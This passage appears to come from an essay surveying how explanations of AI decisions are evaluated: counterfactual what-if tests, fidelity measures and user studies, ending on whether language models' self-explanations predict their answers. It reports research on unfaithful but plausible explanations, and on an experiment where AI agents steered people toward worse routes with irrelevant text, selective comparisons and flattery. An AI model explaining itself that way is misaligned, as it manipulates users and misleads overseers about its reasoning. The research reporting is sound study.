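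Kim's remedy can fail for this reason. The examiner might ask Rosa about owning a flat, a house or a farm, but if each question describes somebody who has lived there for years, she will get every one right. Her answers will be correct and consistent, as Kim requires, but she will have reached them for the wrong reason. She is much like Smith, who was right about the coins because of a false belief about who would get the job.

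Questions that separate the two features expose Rosa's mistake. What if she owned her flat but had still moved in two years ago? What if she rented it but had lived there for ten years? She will get both wrong. Khalifa points out that controlled experiments work this way. Following James Woodward, he describes an ideal intervention as one that changes the suspected cause without affecting the outcome by any other route, which rules out other explanations. Past applications don't separate the two features, because people who own their homes also tend to have lived in them longer.

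The obvious first question therefore changes only the feature named in the explanation. The examiner has to state that everything else stays the same and mark the answer by running the model. In Rosa's case, this check shows that renting wasn't the reason for the decision, but it doesn't show what the reason was. To find out, the bank can change each of the other entries in her file in turn and see which changes reverse the decision. This takes little computation even with 30 entries, though it can miss features that matter only in combination.

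Some features are hard to separate. Nobody aged 20 has lived at the same address for 30 years, and we would learn little about how a model treats real people from its output for such an applicant. If two features always vary together in practice, confusing them won't lead to wrong predictions. The confusion may still matter to someone who wants to contest the decision, particularly if one of the features is race. Rosa could also separate her two features by accident if she bought a flat to improve her chances of getting the loan. Her time at her address would reset to zero, and the model would refuse her.

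The examiner should score the separating questions on their own, because an average over 100 questions could hide five wrong answers. The test must also include enough of them to rule out guessing. On ten such questions, someone who understood the decision would get nearly all of them right, a guesser would get about five, and Rosa would get none.

### When the explanation itself is lucky

Now suppose the bank's method gives Rosa the true reason, but only because it always names the first entry in the file, which happens to be the time at her address. She will answer every question correctly, including those that distinguish renting from having moved recently. The method is like Pritchard's partygoer, who gives the right answer with no idea what caused the fire. Pritchard and Grimm would say that Rosa doesn't understand the decision, while Kvanvig and Morris could say that she does.

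Questioning Rosa can't settle this, because she would get the same perfect score whether or not the method was reliable. The examiner would have to try the method on other decisions, preferably from models whose workings are already known. The method's reliability matters little to Rosa, who can act on this explanation as well as on any other true one, but it matters a great deal to a bank that plans to use the method for its next thousand applicants.

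## How do these criteria differ from measures of fidelity?

A fidelity measure compares an explanation with the model, without anyone having to read the explanation. Kim's test could use such a measure, since its accuracy condition requires an explanation to correspond to the AI's internal workings, but Kim doesn't say how to check this. Researchers have devised many automatic checks. Most involve changing the input, the training data or the model itself and testing whether the result fits the explanation.

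### Checks that need no readers

LIME's stand-in model, usually a weighted sum of the features, is supposed to imitate the black box near one case, so the obvious check is whether the two models agree. For a refused loan application, an examiner would make copies with small changes, such as a slightly higher income or one year less in the job, run both models on each copy, and count how often their decisions match. If they match on 92 of 100 copies, the fidelity is 92%. This figure depends on how much the copies differ from the original. If the copies are so similar that the black box refuses every one, a stand-in that always predicts refusal will score 100%, and the applicant will learn nothing from it.

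For explanations that pick out important features, researchers usually delete features and watch the output. Jay DeYoung and colleagues proposed two such scores in 2020, based on the probability that the model gives to its original decision:

sufficiency = probability with the full input − probability with only the named features

comprehensiveness = probability with the full input − probability without the named features

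Despite the name, a lower sufficiency score is better, because it means the features the explanation cites are enough to produce the decision. For comprehensiveness, a higher score is better, because it means the decision depends on those features.

Infidelity, which Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, also tests the size of the weights. It alters the input at random and compares the change in output that the weights predict with the actual change:

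infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

If the weights predict that a lower income will cut the probability of approval by 0.10, but the probability falls by 0.04, the squared error is 0.0036.

One weakness of these measures is that the model may react to the strangeness of the altered input rather than to the missing information. *DocXEval* (2026), a comparison of explanation methods for models that process documents, therefore used the replacements that disturbed the model least.

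Sara Hooker and colleagues' "remove and retrain" method (2019) deletes the supposedly important features from the training data and trains a new model on what is left. Because the new model has learned from inputs with gaps, a drop in its accuracy suggests that the missing features carried useful information. But the new model may rely on different features from the original. If a bank's model relied on postcodes, a new one might get the same information from names and lose no accuracy, which would wrongly suggest that the original hadn't used postcodes. Krishna, Han and colleagues add in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) that people often need explanations of models they can't access and so can't retrain.

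In a fourth check, which Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018 for heatmaps of images, the examiner replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers and makes the heatmap again. This destroys what the network had learned, so if the new heatmap looks the same as the original, the original can't have shown anything the network had learned. Some existing methods failed this check. Passing it proves much less, since a method that gave every feature the opposite of its true weight would also pass.

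Kim's accuracy condition refers to a model's internal workings, which checks that compare outputs don't examine directly. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that judging an explanation by whether it reproduces the model's decisions assumes that models that make the same decisions reason in the same way. This assumption is doubtful, but what-if questions don't depend on it, because the right answers are outputs of the model.

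### One explanation, several claims

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with both a low income and high debts, and also anyone with both a short time in the job and a recent default. An applicant has all four problems. Deleting a problem means replacing it with a normal value.

| Explanation | Decision if she has only these problems | Decision if she has only the other problems |
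|---|---|---|
| Low income and high debts | Refusal | Refusal |
| Low income and a recent default | Approval | Approval |

The explanation that names income and debts gets the best possible sufficiency score, because those two problems are enough for a refusal. It gets the worst possible comprehensiveness score, because the bank would still refuse the applicant if she had neither problem. The explanation that names income and the default gets the opposite scores. Those two problems aren't enough for a refusal, but she could get the loan by fixing them.

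In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can conflict with one another. They argue that this happens because a list of features is ambiguous. It may mean that the decision depended on these features, or that they were enough to produce it. After rewriting eight measures in a common form, they conclude that the choice between measures should depend on what the explanation is for. What-if questions are clearer than lists of features because each one is about the result of a specified change.

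Another of their examples concerns a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, which uses Shapley values to choose the reasons given for a refusal. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 points equally, giving 2 to each factor, so the bank's two main reasons are late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points. If the bank had the applicant's credit use wrong, the list would give her no reason to check it. The list correctly reports the shares that the method assigns, but she would still give the wrong answer if asked which single correction would help her most.

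### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness, their word for fidelity, from plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. A program that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones may well produce plausible explanations, but nothing guarantees that they are faithful. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind for a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning.

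They advise against using human judgement to measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model. They also advise against measuring it by how well people perform a task with the explanation. As an example, they imagine a program that explains a text classifier by highlighting random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users make better decisions because the highlights look more convincing when the classifier is right, but the highlights don't reflect how the classifier works.

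This program would even do well on some prediction tests. A user who sees highlighted commas in a glowing film review could learn to infer that the classifier had wrongly called the review negative. But the user couldn't tell what the classifier would do if the reviewer had left out the word "brilliant". Kim's what-if questions would therefore reveal this weakness, as long as the examiner shows no new highlights for the altered review and checks the answers by running the classifier on it. Such a test also avoids the problem with human judgement, because people answer questions about the model instead of rating the explanation.

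Understanding an explanation is different from finding it plausible. An applicant may think it absurd that a bank's model relies on her postcode, yet correctly predict what the model would do if she moved. In a follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg treat plausibility as an incentive of the explainer and call pursuing it an ethical issue.

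Their 2020 opinion piece on faithfulness also argues that researchers should stop asking whether a method is faithful or not. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will be wrong for some inputs, and researchers can too easily reject any method by finding one. They ask instead for degrees of faithfulness and a way to tell when a method is faithful enough to be useful. This is close to Kim's "reasonably accurate" and likewise doesn't specify how much is enough.

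Explanations that look most like human ones may do worse on fidelity measures. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compared explanations that highlight single words, pairs of words or pairs of phrases. It made 12 comparisons across two language models, two datasets and three ways of calculating importance weights. Pairs of phrases never had the best score for comprehensiveness, a fidelity measure, but they matched the parts that people had marked as important better than single words did, and they helped most with predicting the model's outputs in 9 of the 12 comparisons. The predictors were other language models trained for the task, so this doesn't show what would have helped people.

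### When explanation methods disagree

In 2022, Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

The group then compared six methods on four datasets. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of their top 11 words in the same position. For images, LIME and a version of SHAP, both of which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean identical rankings), while two methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001. In 86% of the responses to a follow-up survey, people either chose by an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

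Newer work has also found that explanation methods disagree. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk models, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but ranked them differently. LIME's top feature, owning a home, ranked eleventh in SHAP. *DocXEval* found that methods disagreed about what kind of information a model had used to classify scanned documents. The model's own attention weights pointed mostly to the page image, while another method, integrated gradients, pointed mainly to the text.

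LIME and SHAP may disagree and both be correct, because they describe different things. LIME's weights are the slopes of a simple model near one case, while SHAP divides up a difference between two outputs. Readers rarely know this. An applicant who wanted to know which change would help most could get a different answer from each list.

### Do the measures agree?

Fidelity measures could help to settle these disputes if they agreed with one another. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), an early study by Richard Tomsett and colleagues found that several popular measures correlated only weakly, and that the method ranked highest by one measure often came last on another. *XAI-Units* (2025) points out that nobody knows the true weights for most models, so a measure usually shows only how methods compare with one another.

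*A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) tested four fidelity measures on a transparent model, for which the correct explanation was known. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, cite it as evidence that widely used measures can fail to give the correct scores even on such a model.

In 2026, *DocXEval* tested 13 explanation methods on four models and eight datasets, and five fidelity measures ranked the methods in similar orders. All five work by deleting features and used the same replacement values, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The infidelity measure didn't correlate with any other fidelity measure and gave nearly all the methods almost the same score.

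Selbæk and Hammer tested measures by damaging explanations. Each explanation had a curve for every feature, such as income, showing how the prediction changes with that feature. They added random noise to the curves or shuffled their values, so that the effect of a high income could be assigned to a low one. The table shows how often each measure gave the intact explanation the better score, averaged over 13 datasets, where guessing would give 50%.

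| Measure | What it checks | Mild noise | Shuffled values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Whether replacing features with larger weights changes the output more | 94.0% | 99.8% |
| Rebuilt predictions | Whether adding up the curves reproduces the model's predictions | 93.2% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | Whether the explanation stays stable when the input changes slightly | 95.7% | 95.6% |
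| Infidelity | Whether the weights predict the size of changes in the output | 75.7% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | Whether a few features have most of the weight | 36.8% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | Whether the weight is spread over many features | 34.1% | 28.3% |

Infidelity did worse than guessing on shuffled explanations, apparently because shuffling doesn't change the overall size of the weights. Benchmarks often report sparseness and complexity alongside fidelity, although neither measures it, and readers may take a better score to mean a better explanation. In this test, the damaged explanation usually got the better score on them. Faithfulness correlation and rebuilt predictions did well, but detecting deliberate damage is easier than choosing between two reasonable explanations.

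Faithfulness measures for language models' written reasoning have a similar problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) reports that training a model to do better on one measure didn't reliably improve its scores on others. For now, a high fidelity score means little unless we know which measure produced it and what that measure tests.

### Forty weights or one rule?

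Even a perfect measure of fidelity would not show whether a reader can understand an explanation. Selbæk and Hammer accept that a method would score well on their measure even if it scattered its information across forty features, which would make it useless to a practitioner.

Suppose that a bank's model answers only yes or no, and that people have to predict its answers to a set of what-if questions. Let *f* be the share of questions on which the explanation implies the model's true output, and *c* the chance that a person draws the answer that the explanation implies. A person can be right in two ways. Either the explanation is right and the person follows it, or the explanation is wrong and the person misreads it, since two errors cancel out on a yes/no question. If *f* and *c* are independent, then:

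expected score = *f* × *c* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *c*)

One explanation is a list of forty exact weights. It is almost always right, but hardly anyone can add up the weights in their head. The other is a single plain rule, such as "The bank refuses people who earn less than $50,000."

| Explanation | *f* | *c* | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forty exact weights | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| One plain rule | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

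The weights would score higher on a fidelity measure, although people who read them do little better than guessing. The rule would score higher on a what-if test, even if *f* and *c* were not independent. The what-if score could range only from 0.53 to 0.57 for the weights and from 0.80 to 0.90 for the rule. The lowest scores occur if people misread the explanation only where it is right, and the highest if they misread it as often as possible where it is wrong.

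Fidelity still limits what a careful reader can score. Someone who always draws the implied answer (*c* = 1) gets a score of *f*, which is 0.98 with the weights and 0.85 with the rule. An auditor who can work out the answer in a spreadsheet should therefore choose the weights. The weights become the better choice for other readers once those readers draw the implied answer from them about 83% of the time.

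The formula also shows which improvements are worth making. Raising the fidelity of the weights from 0.98 to 1 would increase the expected score only from 0.548 to 0.55, while giving people a calculator that raised *c* from 0.55 to 0.75 would increase it to 0.74. Improving fidelity makes more sense for the rule, because people already understand the rule.

A test score alone doesn't show whether the explanation was inaccurate or the reader misunderstood it. Swapping *f* and *c* leaves the score unchanged, so a score of 0.55 could also come from a clear explanation that was right only 55% of the time. The bank would need to replace that explanation with a more accurate one, whereas it would need to present the weights more clearly. The examiner can tell these cases apart by marking every answer against both the explanation and the model. Marking against the explanation, as Kim does, gives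 an estimate of *c*, and marking against the model gives the person's actual score. Comparing the explanation with the model gives *f*.

As with the credit formula that left out race, a good average can hide the cases that matter most. Suppose 4 of every 100 questions are about people with good incomes who took long parental leave, and the model refuses them the loan. The rule implies they would get it, so it is wrong about all four. People would get about 85% of the other questions right but only 5% of these, and their overall score would still be 0.82. People who understood the rule better would do worse on these four questions. The list of weights would include parental leave, but most readers would miss it among the other 39 entries.

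## What have studies with people found?

Only an experiment with people can show whether they draw the conclusions that an explanation supports. But user studies measure four quite different things. Take a loan officer who decides on applications with a model's help:

- Ratings: she says how satisfying, clear or complete she finds the model's explanations.
- Trust: she says how much she trusts the model, or the researchers count how often she follows its advice.
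- Joint performance: the researchers count how many sound decisions she makes with the model's help.
- Prediction: she says what the model will decide, and the researchers check her answer against its output.

Ratings and self-reported trust are opinions, even when the question mentions understanding. On the checklist in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, for example, people report whether an explanation helps them understand the software, but their understanding isn't tested. Joint performance has right and wrong answers, but they are about borrowers rather than the model, so a loan officer who always follows an accurate model will make good decisions without understanding any of them. Only asking people to predict the model's decisions comes close to Kim's counterfactual condition, because the right answers are facts about the model.

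Researchers test prediction in two ways. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input with its output and predict what the model will do with an altered version, as in Kim's what-if questions. In both cases, the result that matters is the improvement:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

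If people predict 63% of a model's outputs without an explanation and 70% with one, the gain is 7 percentage points.

### Five explanation methods on trial

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, set out to measure this gain without the flaws of earlier studies. Three of those had people predict the same outputs that the explanations described. A LIME explanation includes an estimate of the model's output, so anyone who reads it can copy the answer. Hase and Bansal therefore kept the explained examples apart from the test questions in their forward test, which had four steps:

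1. People study 16 examples, each with the correct answer and the model's output.
2. They predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the same new inputs again.

In the counterfactual test, people saw an input, the correct answer, the model's output and an altered version of the input. They predicted the model's output for the altered version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

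One set of questions was about a model that classified sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative, and the other was about a model that predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The models were right about 80% of the time, so people could have scored well by ignoring the model and giving the correct answer themselves. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal chose inputs on which the model was wrong as often as it was right. They also made sure that the model's output stayed the same for half of the altered inputs.

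The participants were 32 trained undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They gave 2,166 usable responses about five methods, one of which was LIME. Anchor gives a rule that makes the output very likely. Prototypes point to the most similar known example. Decision boundary shows step by step how a few edits would reverse the output. The fifth method was a composite of the other four. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the same responses grouped first by data and then by type of test.

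| Method | Movie reviews | Income records | New inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +0.99 | **+11.25** | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototypes | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | **+9.53** |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

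Only the two results in bold were statistically significant: LIME on income records (p = .014) and prototypes on altered inputs (p = .032). Even these are weaker than they look, because in twenty comparisons with a 5% cutoff, we should expect about one significant result by chance. People also answered the same questions twice, and no group repeated them without explanations, so some of the gain may come from practice. On the other hand, the margins of error were mostly 8 to 13 points either way, so the study could easily have missed a real gain of 5 points. The prototype result also concerns a different sort of system, because the prototypes were part of a model built to classify by similarity and didn't explain an existing black box.

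One of the failures shows how a correct explanation can leave a what-if question unanswered. The model had classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for this output. The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and made other changes, so the rule no longer applied and gave people no basis for predicting the new output. After people had seen explanations from the various methods, only 7 of their 13 answers to this question were right.

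People also rated from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". These ratings did not predict who would answer correctly. For movie reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for income records was nearly the same. Hase and Bansal caution that this doesn't prove there is no link. On income records, LIME had both the highest average rating (5.36) and the largest gain in accuracy. But the composite had the second-highest rating (5.10) and raised accuracy by only 0.33 points, so a researcher who picked the two top-rated methods would have included one that barely helped.

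### Letting people experiment with the model

Sixteen examples may be too few to learn from, and some of the undergraduates said they had trouble remembering them. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) showed people many more examples. Their 173 participants tried to predict whether a model would classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. After each guess, they had up to three minutes to edit the review so that the model became less confident or changed its output, without changing what the review conveyed about the stay. They saw the effect of every edit within seconds. During training, most groups also saw highlights on the words that an explanation method identified as important. Each person worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, and saw the model's output for about 225 different texts on average, including edited versions.

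The task suits a test of explanations because people know so little about it beforehand. They can tell fake reviews from genuine ones only about 60% of the time, while the models managed almost 90%. Most of the groups worked with BERT, a neural network for text:

| Explanation during training | Outputs predicted correctly | Test reviews whose output people reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
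| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| Word weights from a simple imitation of BERT | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| The same weights and a list of 40 telltale words | 55.7% | 31.6% |

None of the explanations significantly improved people's predictions of BERT's output. They didn't significantly improve predictions for a simpler model that adds up a weight for each word either, although researchers usually consider such models easy to interpret. But people who had studied the list of telltale words reversed BERT's output far more often than people who had no explanation, even though they couldn't see the list during the test.

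Arora and colleagues suggest that people can pick up a few associations and use them without knowing how all the words in a review combine. Reversing an output also left more room for error than predicting one. People needed only one edit that worked and could keep trying while they watched the model's confidence change on the screen, whereas predicting an output meant weighing everything in the review and getting one attempt. A rejected applicant usually can't try out changes on the bank's model, so a list of influential factors may help her less than it helped these participants.

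The most useful explanation in this experiment described the model's general behavior, whereas LIME and integrated gradients explained one output at a time. Applicants don't usually get general explanations like this.

### Yes-or-no features are easier

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested the counterfactual explanations that companies often give to customers. Their 127 participants predicted whether a simulated app would judge someone to be over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used units drunk, drinking time, body weight, sex, and whether the person had eaten. Participants judged 40 cases and learned the app's answer after each one, then judged 40 new cases without help.

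After each of the first 40 answers, one group read a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another group read that he was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and a control group read only that he was over the limit. Over both halves of the experiment, the counterfactual group predicted 63.6% of the app's answers correctly, the "because" group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. Only the 4.6-point difference between the counterfactual and control groups was significant.

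A counterfactual gives people an extra case to learn from, since it includes the app's answer for 3 units as well as for 4. That extra case may be the only reason the counterfactuals helped. A study could test this by giving the control group the same number of additional cases without calling them explanations.

Ratings were again a poor guide to accuracy. The "because" group was significantly less satisfied than the counterfactual group and trusted the app less, but the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. The "because" group's average ratings were also lower than those of the control group, which had received no reasons.

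All three groups did better on questions about sex and about whether the person had eaten than on questions about units, weight or time. They also improved between the first and second halves, but only on these two features. The improvement didn't depend on the type of explanation, so Warren and colleagues attribute it to practice. They suspect the difference between features comes from how many values each can have. The cases included 60 different drinking times and 36 different weights, but only two values for sex. An examiner who asks mostly about features with only two values could overestimate how well people understand a decision. In a loan application, many of the entries people most want to ask about, such as income and debt, are amounts that can take many values.

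### Predicting a model and deciding well

People who can better predict a model's output don't always make better decisions with its help. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some saw the model's weight for each feature, while others saw only its price estimates. In the main experiment, the model gave everyone the same estimate for almost every apartment, so only the presentation differed.

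People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its prices. People who saw all eight weights of the eight-feature model, which describe it fully and exactly, were the worst. They did worse even than people who saw no weights, though the researchers made this comparison after seeing the data.

The model overvalued bathrooms at $350,000 each, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one. People who could see the model's weights had the best chance of noticing this, but they corrected the inflated price less than people who couldn't see them (p = .003). A second experiment with prices cut to a tenth gave the same result. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where people estimated every price before seeing the model. It returned in the fourth, except among people who read a warning that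 the apartment had an unusual layout.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights distracted people from the odd layout. People who had correctly predicted the model's high price may also have kept their own estimates close to it. Those who couldn't see the weights seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the layout. That assumption was wrong but improved their own estimates, so a prediction test would have given them a low score in a case where they made the better decision.

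*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared prediction with decision-making. Both online experiments used photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. In one, 183 people predicted the AI's decision, and in the other, 102 people made the judgement themselves, most with the AI's advice. The explanations either showed four meals the AI treated as similar or listed the ingredients it had recognised.

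In the prediction task, people were right 64% of the time with either explanation, and 62% of them preferred the similar meals. In the decision task, 63% preferred the list of ingredients, and people also trusted it more. But when the AI's advice was wrong, they reached the right answer 63% of the time with the similar meals and only 48% of the time with the ingredients.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that prediction tasks can mislead researchers about how people will use an AI. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's output, but they can skip it when making a decision. A small follow-up study supports this. When 11 people had to think aloud while making decisions, 8 preferred the similar meals, as people in the prediction task had.

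This is a good reason not to choose explanations for doctors or loan officers by a prediction test alone. It is a weaker objection to Kim's proposal, because a rejected applicant isn't making a joint decision with the bank's model. She wants to know why she was rejected and has good reason to read the explanation closely. The prediction task was also weak. The explanation appeared beside the meal in question, and no group made predictions without an explanation, so we can't tell whether either explanation helped people predict.

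### Do people know how much they understand?

People often overestimate how well they understand how things work, so researchers can't rely on simply asking them. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Rozenblit and Keil tested people's judgments of their own understanding. People rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of them work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain the objects. They overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or recipes. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the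 trees*, found it again for devices in three studies with 607 people.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who use SHAP. They showed 107 people recruited online a table of loan requests, with a model's estimate of the risk that each borrower would default. These are the average ratings that people gave their own understanding, from 1 to 7:

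- after seeing only the model's estimates: 4.33
- after exploring the SHAP values: 4.75
- after writing down how the model works: 4.61
- after answering eight prediction questions: 4.63
- after seeing which answers were right: 3.64

The SHAP values made people feel that they understood the model better. But on average, people answered only 2.66 of the eight questions in the prediction test correctly, compared with 1.86 by guessing. They corrected their self-ratings only after seeing their results, not after taking the test, and then rated themselves lower than they had before seeing any explanation. Chromik and colleagues also supervised 40 people by video call. These people spent longer on every task and did lower their ratings after writing their explanations, from 4.60 to 3.95, but they answered only slightly more questions correctly (2.85). Nobody took the prediction test without having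 seen the SHAP values, so the experiment shows that people overrated their understanding but not how much the values contributed to that understanding.

People also draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues gave 200 people faithful explanations of simple models that predicted diseases. For each explanation, people answered "true", "false" or "cannot infer" to one statement that it settled and one that it left open. One explanation was a chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall. It showed whether glucose was the most important factor, but not whether a higher insulin level would raise or lower the predicted risk.

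The explanations that people understood best were also the ones they most often read too much into. For statements that the explanation settled, people answered correctly 85% of the time with a map of how the output changed with two measurements, 68% with the importance chart and 53% with counterfactuals. People who saw counterfactuals were the most likely to recognise when a statement went beyond the explanation, but they did so only 39% of the time. People who didn't recognise this tended to be more confident than those who did.

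Some of these mistakes may have other causes, such as a dislike of answering "cannot infer" or existing beliefs about insulin and diabetes. Still, it would be useful to add a "cannot infer" option to Kim's test. Both of Kim's examples require a definite answer, so someone who reads too much into an explanation will sometimes be marked correct.

### Persuaded by empty explanations

Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, tested how easily explanations can persuade people to act against their own interests. They showed 50 people maps with several routes, each marked with its travel time. People picked a route, received a recommendation from an AI agent for a route that was typically longer, and then chose again. The agents gave four kinds of explanation:

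- Agent A wrote at length about road networks and traffic signals. All of it was true, and none of it was a reason to take the route.
- Agent B compared its route only with slower ones.
- Agent C talked about general formulas for speed and distance.
- Agent D flattered people for their good taste.

Of the 50 participants, 44 (88%) changed their route at least once. Agents A and B succeeded more than 43% of the time, C 15% and D 18%. Another agent recommended a bad route without an explicit explanation, only a table ranking the routes by speed, and succeeded 10.7% of the time. So flattery and formulas added little to the bare recommendation, while the long text and the selective comparison made it about four times as persuasive. When people could choose an agent to install in their own car, 78% picked A or B.

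The experiment measured how persuasive the explanations were and did not ask participants to say what an agent would have recommended under other conditions. The explanation that scored highest on trust was a page of true but irrelevant remarks about traffic.

Two experiments from 2026, Baer and colleagues' on heatmaps and Correll and colleagues' on a discriminatory model, fit the older results, since most participants in both couldn't say what the model relied on. Neither repeats Hase and Bansal's design, so they leave open whether LIME or prototypes would do better with a larger group of people. But Baer and colleagues' heatmaps were correct by construction, which makes it harder to blame the earlier poor results on outdated methods.

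### Which of Kim's conditions did the experiments meet?

None of these experiments set out to apply Kim's test, but several of them met parts of it.

| Study | What people answered | Accuracy of the explanations | Protection against luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal | New and altered inputs | Not measured | Scores before explanations, balanced answers |
| Arora and colleagues | New reviews, and edits to reverse the output | Measured for the imitation of BERT (88.2% agreement) | Control group |
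| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Prices of new apartments | Exact, since people saw the model's own weights | Groups that saw no weights |
| Warren and colleagues | New drinkers | Exact for counterfactuals | Control group, 40 balanced questions |
| Chromik and colleagues | New loan requests | Not measured | Comparison with guessing |
| Xuan and colleagues | Statements about the model | Faithful by design | A "cannot infer" option |

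Hase and Bansal came closest to the counterfactual condition, because they asked people about altered versions of a case whose output those people already knew. Most other studies asked about new cases, which people can sometimes get right from a general impression of the model. But Hase and Bansal didn't check how accurate their explanations were, so we can't tell whether people who failed with Anchor or the composite misread a good explanation or correctly followed a bad one. Warren and colleagues had exact counterfactuals, but didn't ask what would change the app's answer for a particular drinker.

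Hase and Bansal's control groups and balanced answers protected well against guessing, and better than anything in Kim's paper. But they asked about only one altered version of each input, so they couldn't check whether people gave consistent answers about the same decision, which Kim suggests doing.

None of these experiments tested all three conditions together. Warren and colleagues' app would be a good place to start, because it follows a known formula and costs almost nothing to run. Researchers could give some people correct explanations of why John was over the limit, others explanations that name the wrong factor, and a control group no explanation. They could then ask everyone what the app would have decided if John had drunk one unit less, weighed 15 kilograms more or eaten beforehand.

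## Do language models' explanations of their own answers help anyone predict them?

A language model can explain an answer in ordinary sentences, so readers don't have to interpret a heatmap or a list of weights. But the explanation only helps them answer what-if questions if the model's other answers are consistent with it. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether it was hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca. GPT-4 said yes, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. Anyone who believed this would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it wasn't.

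Chen and colleagues turned such cases into a test. Language models wrote altered questions related to each explanation, people used the explanation to predict how the model that gave it would answer them, and the researchers compared these predictions with the model's actual answers. They left out any question that the explanation didn't settle. On yes/no questions, people predicted the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 correctly about 80% of the time. It made no clear difference whether the model had reasoned step by step before answering or justified its answer afterwards.

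Nobody predicted the answers without seeing an explanation, though, so the 80% doesn't show that the explanations helped. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly, so people might have done nearly as well by ignoring the explanations and answering the altered questions correctly. The explanations did influence people, because when Chen and colleagues had the models write explanations supporting answers the models had rejected, the share of correct inferences fell from 83% to 38%.

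People also rated how plausible the explanations were, meaning how factually correct and logical. These ratings had almost no correlation with how well the explanations predicted the model's answers (0.01, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Noise in the ratings can't explain this, since different people's ratings correlated at 0.39. Training a model to give explanations that people approve of may therefore not make its behaviour easier to predict.

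### How much do explanations add?

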